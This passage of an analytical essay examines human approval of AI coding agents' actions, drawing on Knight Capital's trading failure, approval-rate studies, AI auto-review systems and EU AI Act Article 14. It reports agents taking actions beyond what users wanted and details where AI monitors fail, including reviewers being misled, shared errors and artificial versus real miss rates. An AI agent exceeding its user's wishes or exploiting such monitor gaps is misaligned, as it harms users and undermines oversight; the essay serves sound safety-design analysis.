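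No person could have approved trades at that rate. Knight relied on its staff to notice trouble and step in, much as the Army did with a Patriot in automatic mode. Their first chance came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails identifying the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

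After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring program raised no alarm and did not display the account's limit, so only someone who already knew the limit could see that the firm had exceeded it. Heavy trading also made the program's reports late and inaccurate. The technology team tried to fix the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

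An automatic limit would have stopped the orders even if nobody understood the fault. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. The SEC's 2010 market access rule already required brokers to block orders that exceeded pre-set credit or capital limits. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

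Setting such a limit is a way to authorize actions in advance, like a captain's decision to switch a Phalanx gun to automatic, and people can do it when they have time to think. However, the limit does little against errors too small to reach it, and a large broker needs generous limits. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices. The SEC also thought a second technician could have caught the missed server with a simple check, at a stage when nobody had to decide within seconds.

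### How often people refuse an agent's requests

An AI agent is a language model that can act for its user, for example by running commands, changing files or sending messages. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have traditionally asked users to approve actions that might do harm. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

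Most of these requests are harmless, so the refusal rate for harmful ones is more informative. Anthropic measured it with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one request containing a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This decline is some of the best evidence that a high volume of requests weakens review, although tiredness may account for part of the decline. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was introducing an automatic alternative. It does not report how often the testers refused safe commands.

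Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. A plan describes a whole piece of work before it starts, so users can more easily compare it with what they wanted. But users probably reject many plans because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate does not show that they would notice a dangerous step.

People also supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted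 to supply technical context or corrections, and the other common reasons also had little to do with danger.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. The data are self-reported, but they suggest that knowing about a danger does not make someone check each request for it.

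*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that fatigue and pressure to deliver may explain some of these approvals. Requests can also give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

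Even an exact description of an action may not reveal the harm. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a report, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, but only the earlier step shows that the report contains what the user wanted to keep private.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, used cases like this to test four kinds of request. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each kind, made 960 decisions. The published approval rates give both refusal rates:

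| What the reviewer saw | Refused harmful requests | Refused legitimate requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but the experiment was too small to tell. Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one dangerous request among hundreds.

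### Screening, restricted environments and escalation

In 2026 both companies began to ask people for approval less often. OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks its access to the network. It used to ask the user whenever it needed to go outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second AI agent reviews these requests instead of the user.

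One example covers 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without any review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under the old arrangement, the user would have faced 720 requests.

Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, because the user can restore earlier versions. Most other actions go through a quick filter that leans toward blocking, and a slower review examines whatever the filter flags. If the review blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to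 step in.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken one could not influence the reviewer's decision.

In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic ran the same dangerous commands through auto mode, which blocked 89% of them. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who choose manual approval may do different work and because an AI model graded the harm.

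In an earlier test by Anthropic, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 such cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission.

Neither company claims its reviewer is infallible. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead OpenAI's version. That reviewer also doesn't check what an agent does inside the sandbox. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

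### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, explicitly mentions automation bias in its rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products. The act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and an ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk.

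The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable those people to understand a system's limits, "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, interpret and override that output, and stop the system safely.

Teaching people about automation error helps only modestly, since the lesson in Skitka's experiment reduced just one of the two kinds. A stop button also has limits. Knight could have disconnected its system from the market, but the SEC found that Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to do so.

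Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the same misleading photograph may fool them both. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The legal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias. A company that sells hiring software can warn about overreliance, but the employer decides how many applications each recruiter must process in an hour. Still, Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the risk and the context of use, so a regulator could argue that an impossible workload violates it.

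No regulator can test that argument yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from December 2027 to the uses the act lists and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Anthropic argues against laws requiring people to approve every action an AI agent takes, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells such agents and so benefits from lighter rules, but its later experiment with paid testers supports its objection to approving every action. The ability to intervene also needs to be tested. Otherwise, a person monitoring an agent can have as little real control as a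 "warm body" at a Patriot console.

### How far the comparison with weapons goes

The case for approving when in doubt is much weaker for an AI agent's actions than for a missile launch, because a crew that hesitates may die, while a user who keeps an agent waiting usually loses only time. A programmer can also let an agent change a copy of a database, examine the result and discard the copy, whereas a missile crew has no way to test a shot before firing at what may be an airliner.

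In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That share is reassuringly small, but it amounts to about 8,000 actions. The estimate relies on an AI model that judged each action separately, and some of the actions may have been tests.

Looking at actions separately can make them seem safer than they are. In the invoice example, the user could have deleted the report until the agent sent it. Undoing a mistake also depends on noticing it, and some mistakes take effect immediately. Knight could not simply cancel its 4 million trades, and nobody can make a password secret again once a stranger has copied it.

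Commercial pressure can shorten a review even without a deadline. Anthropic reports that its business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the busiest programmers may be more likely to choose it. A manager who sees that figure has a reason to discourage pauses. Commanders who want more targets put similar pressure on the officers who approve those targets.

Automatic review is attractive when an agent takes many actions, but an AI reviewer may be wrong in the same cases as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the errors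 were random, they would match a third of the time.

Changing the type of reviewer may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge and found that they made mistakes on the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. OpenAI and Anthropic both described reviewers that run on their own models, an arrangement in which shared errors are most likely.

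These studies tested exam-style questions and grading, so they do not measure how often an agent and its reviewer overlook the same danger. A reviewer also has a narrower task than the agent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer needs something outside the code to check it against, such as a statement of what the code should do. The user's instructions serve this purpose in auto mode, but only if they are specific enough to show that an action goes too far.

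People can share an AI reviewer's errors too. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those (5%), compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, six more than auto mode alone, so adding a hurried human reviewer to auto mode would have been close to a formality.

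### An agent that makes 500 requests a day

Suppose an agent makes 500 requests a day, of which five are harmful. A person could review them all, or screening software could rank them by risk and send the person only the top 10, while the other 490 go ahead without review.

For a person who approves out of habit, the table uses the lowest refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment (5%). For a careful person, it uses the highest in Hossain and colleagues' (76%). The times for reviewing all 500 requests are based on 16 and 33 seconds per request, from the same four-way comparison. The table allows five minutes for each escalated request.

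| Review | Time per day | Harmful requests the person sees | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500, out of habit | 2.3 hours | 5 | 0.25 |
| All 500, carefully | 4.6 hours | 5 | 3.8 |
| Top 10, if they include 4 harmful ones | 50 minutes | 4 | 3.0 |
| Top 10, if they include 1 harmful one | 50 minutes | 1 | 0.8 |

Careful review of every request stops the largest number of harmful requests, but few people could keep it up for more than four hours a day when 99% of the requests are harmless. Escalation makes careful review easier to sustain. If four of the 10 requests escalated each day are harmful, the person has good reason to examine each one, and the proportion is close to the half in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Where harmful requests are much rarer, the person may return to approving requests out of habit. If there were one harmful request every 20 days, the person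 would see 200 escalated requests for each harmful one, even if the software never missed any.

The second scheme depends on the software ranking the harmful requests among the top 10. If the software shares the agent's errors, it will give a low rank to the requests that the agent wrongly considers safe, and the person will never see them to catch the mistake. The ranking also fails if the harm comes from several requests that each look harmless, as with the invoices. Restricting what the 490 unreviewed requests can do and keeping backups limit the damage from what the software misses.

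The user can test the assumption by also reviewing a random 10 of the other 490 requests each day, which would take another 50 minutes. But if the software misses four harmful requests a day, the sample will include one only about once every 12 days. If it misses one a day, that becomes about once every seven weeks.

Planting harmless fake requests would give an answer sooner and would test the person as well as the software, but the fakes have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data but 17% of real actions that went beyond the user's wishes. The two sets involved different kinds of danger, so the gap may not come only from the use of artificial cases. Still, a user who relied on the 5.7% figure would greatly underestimate how often auto mode misses real actions that exceed the user's wishes.
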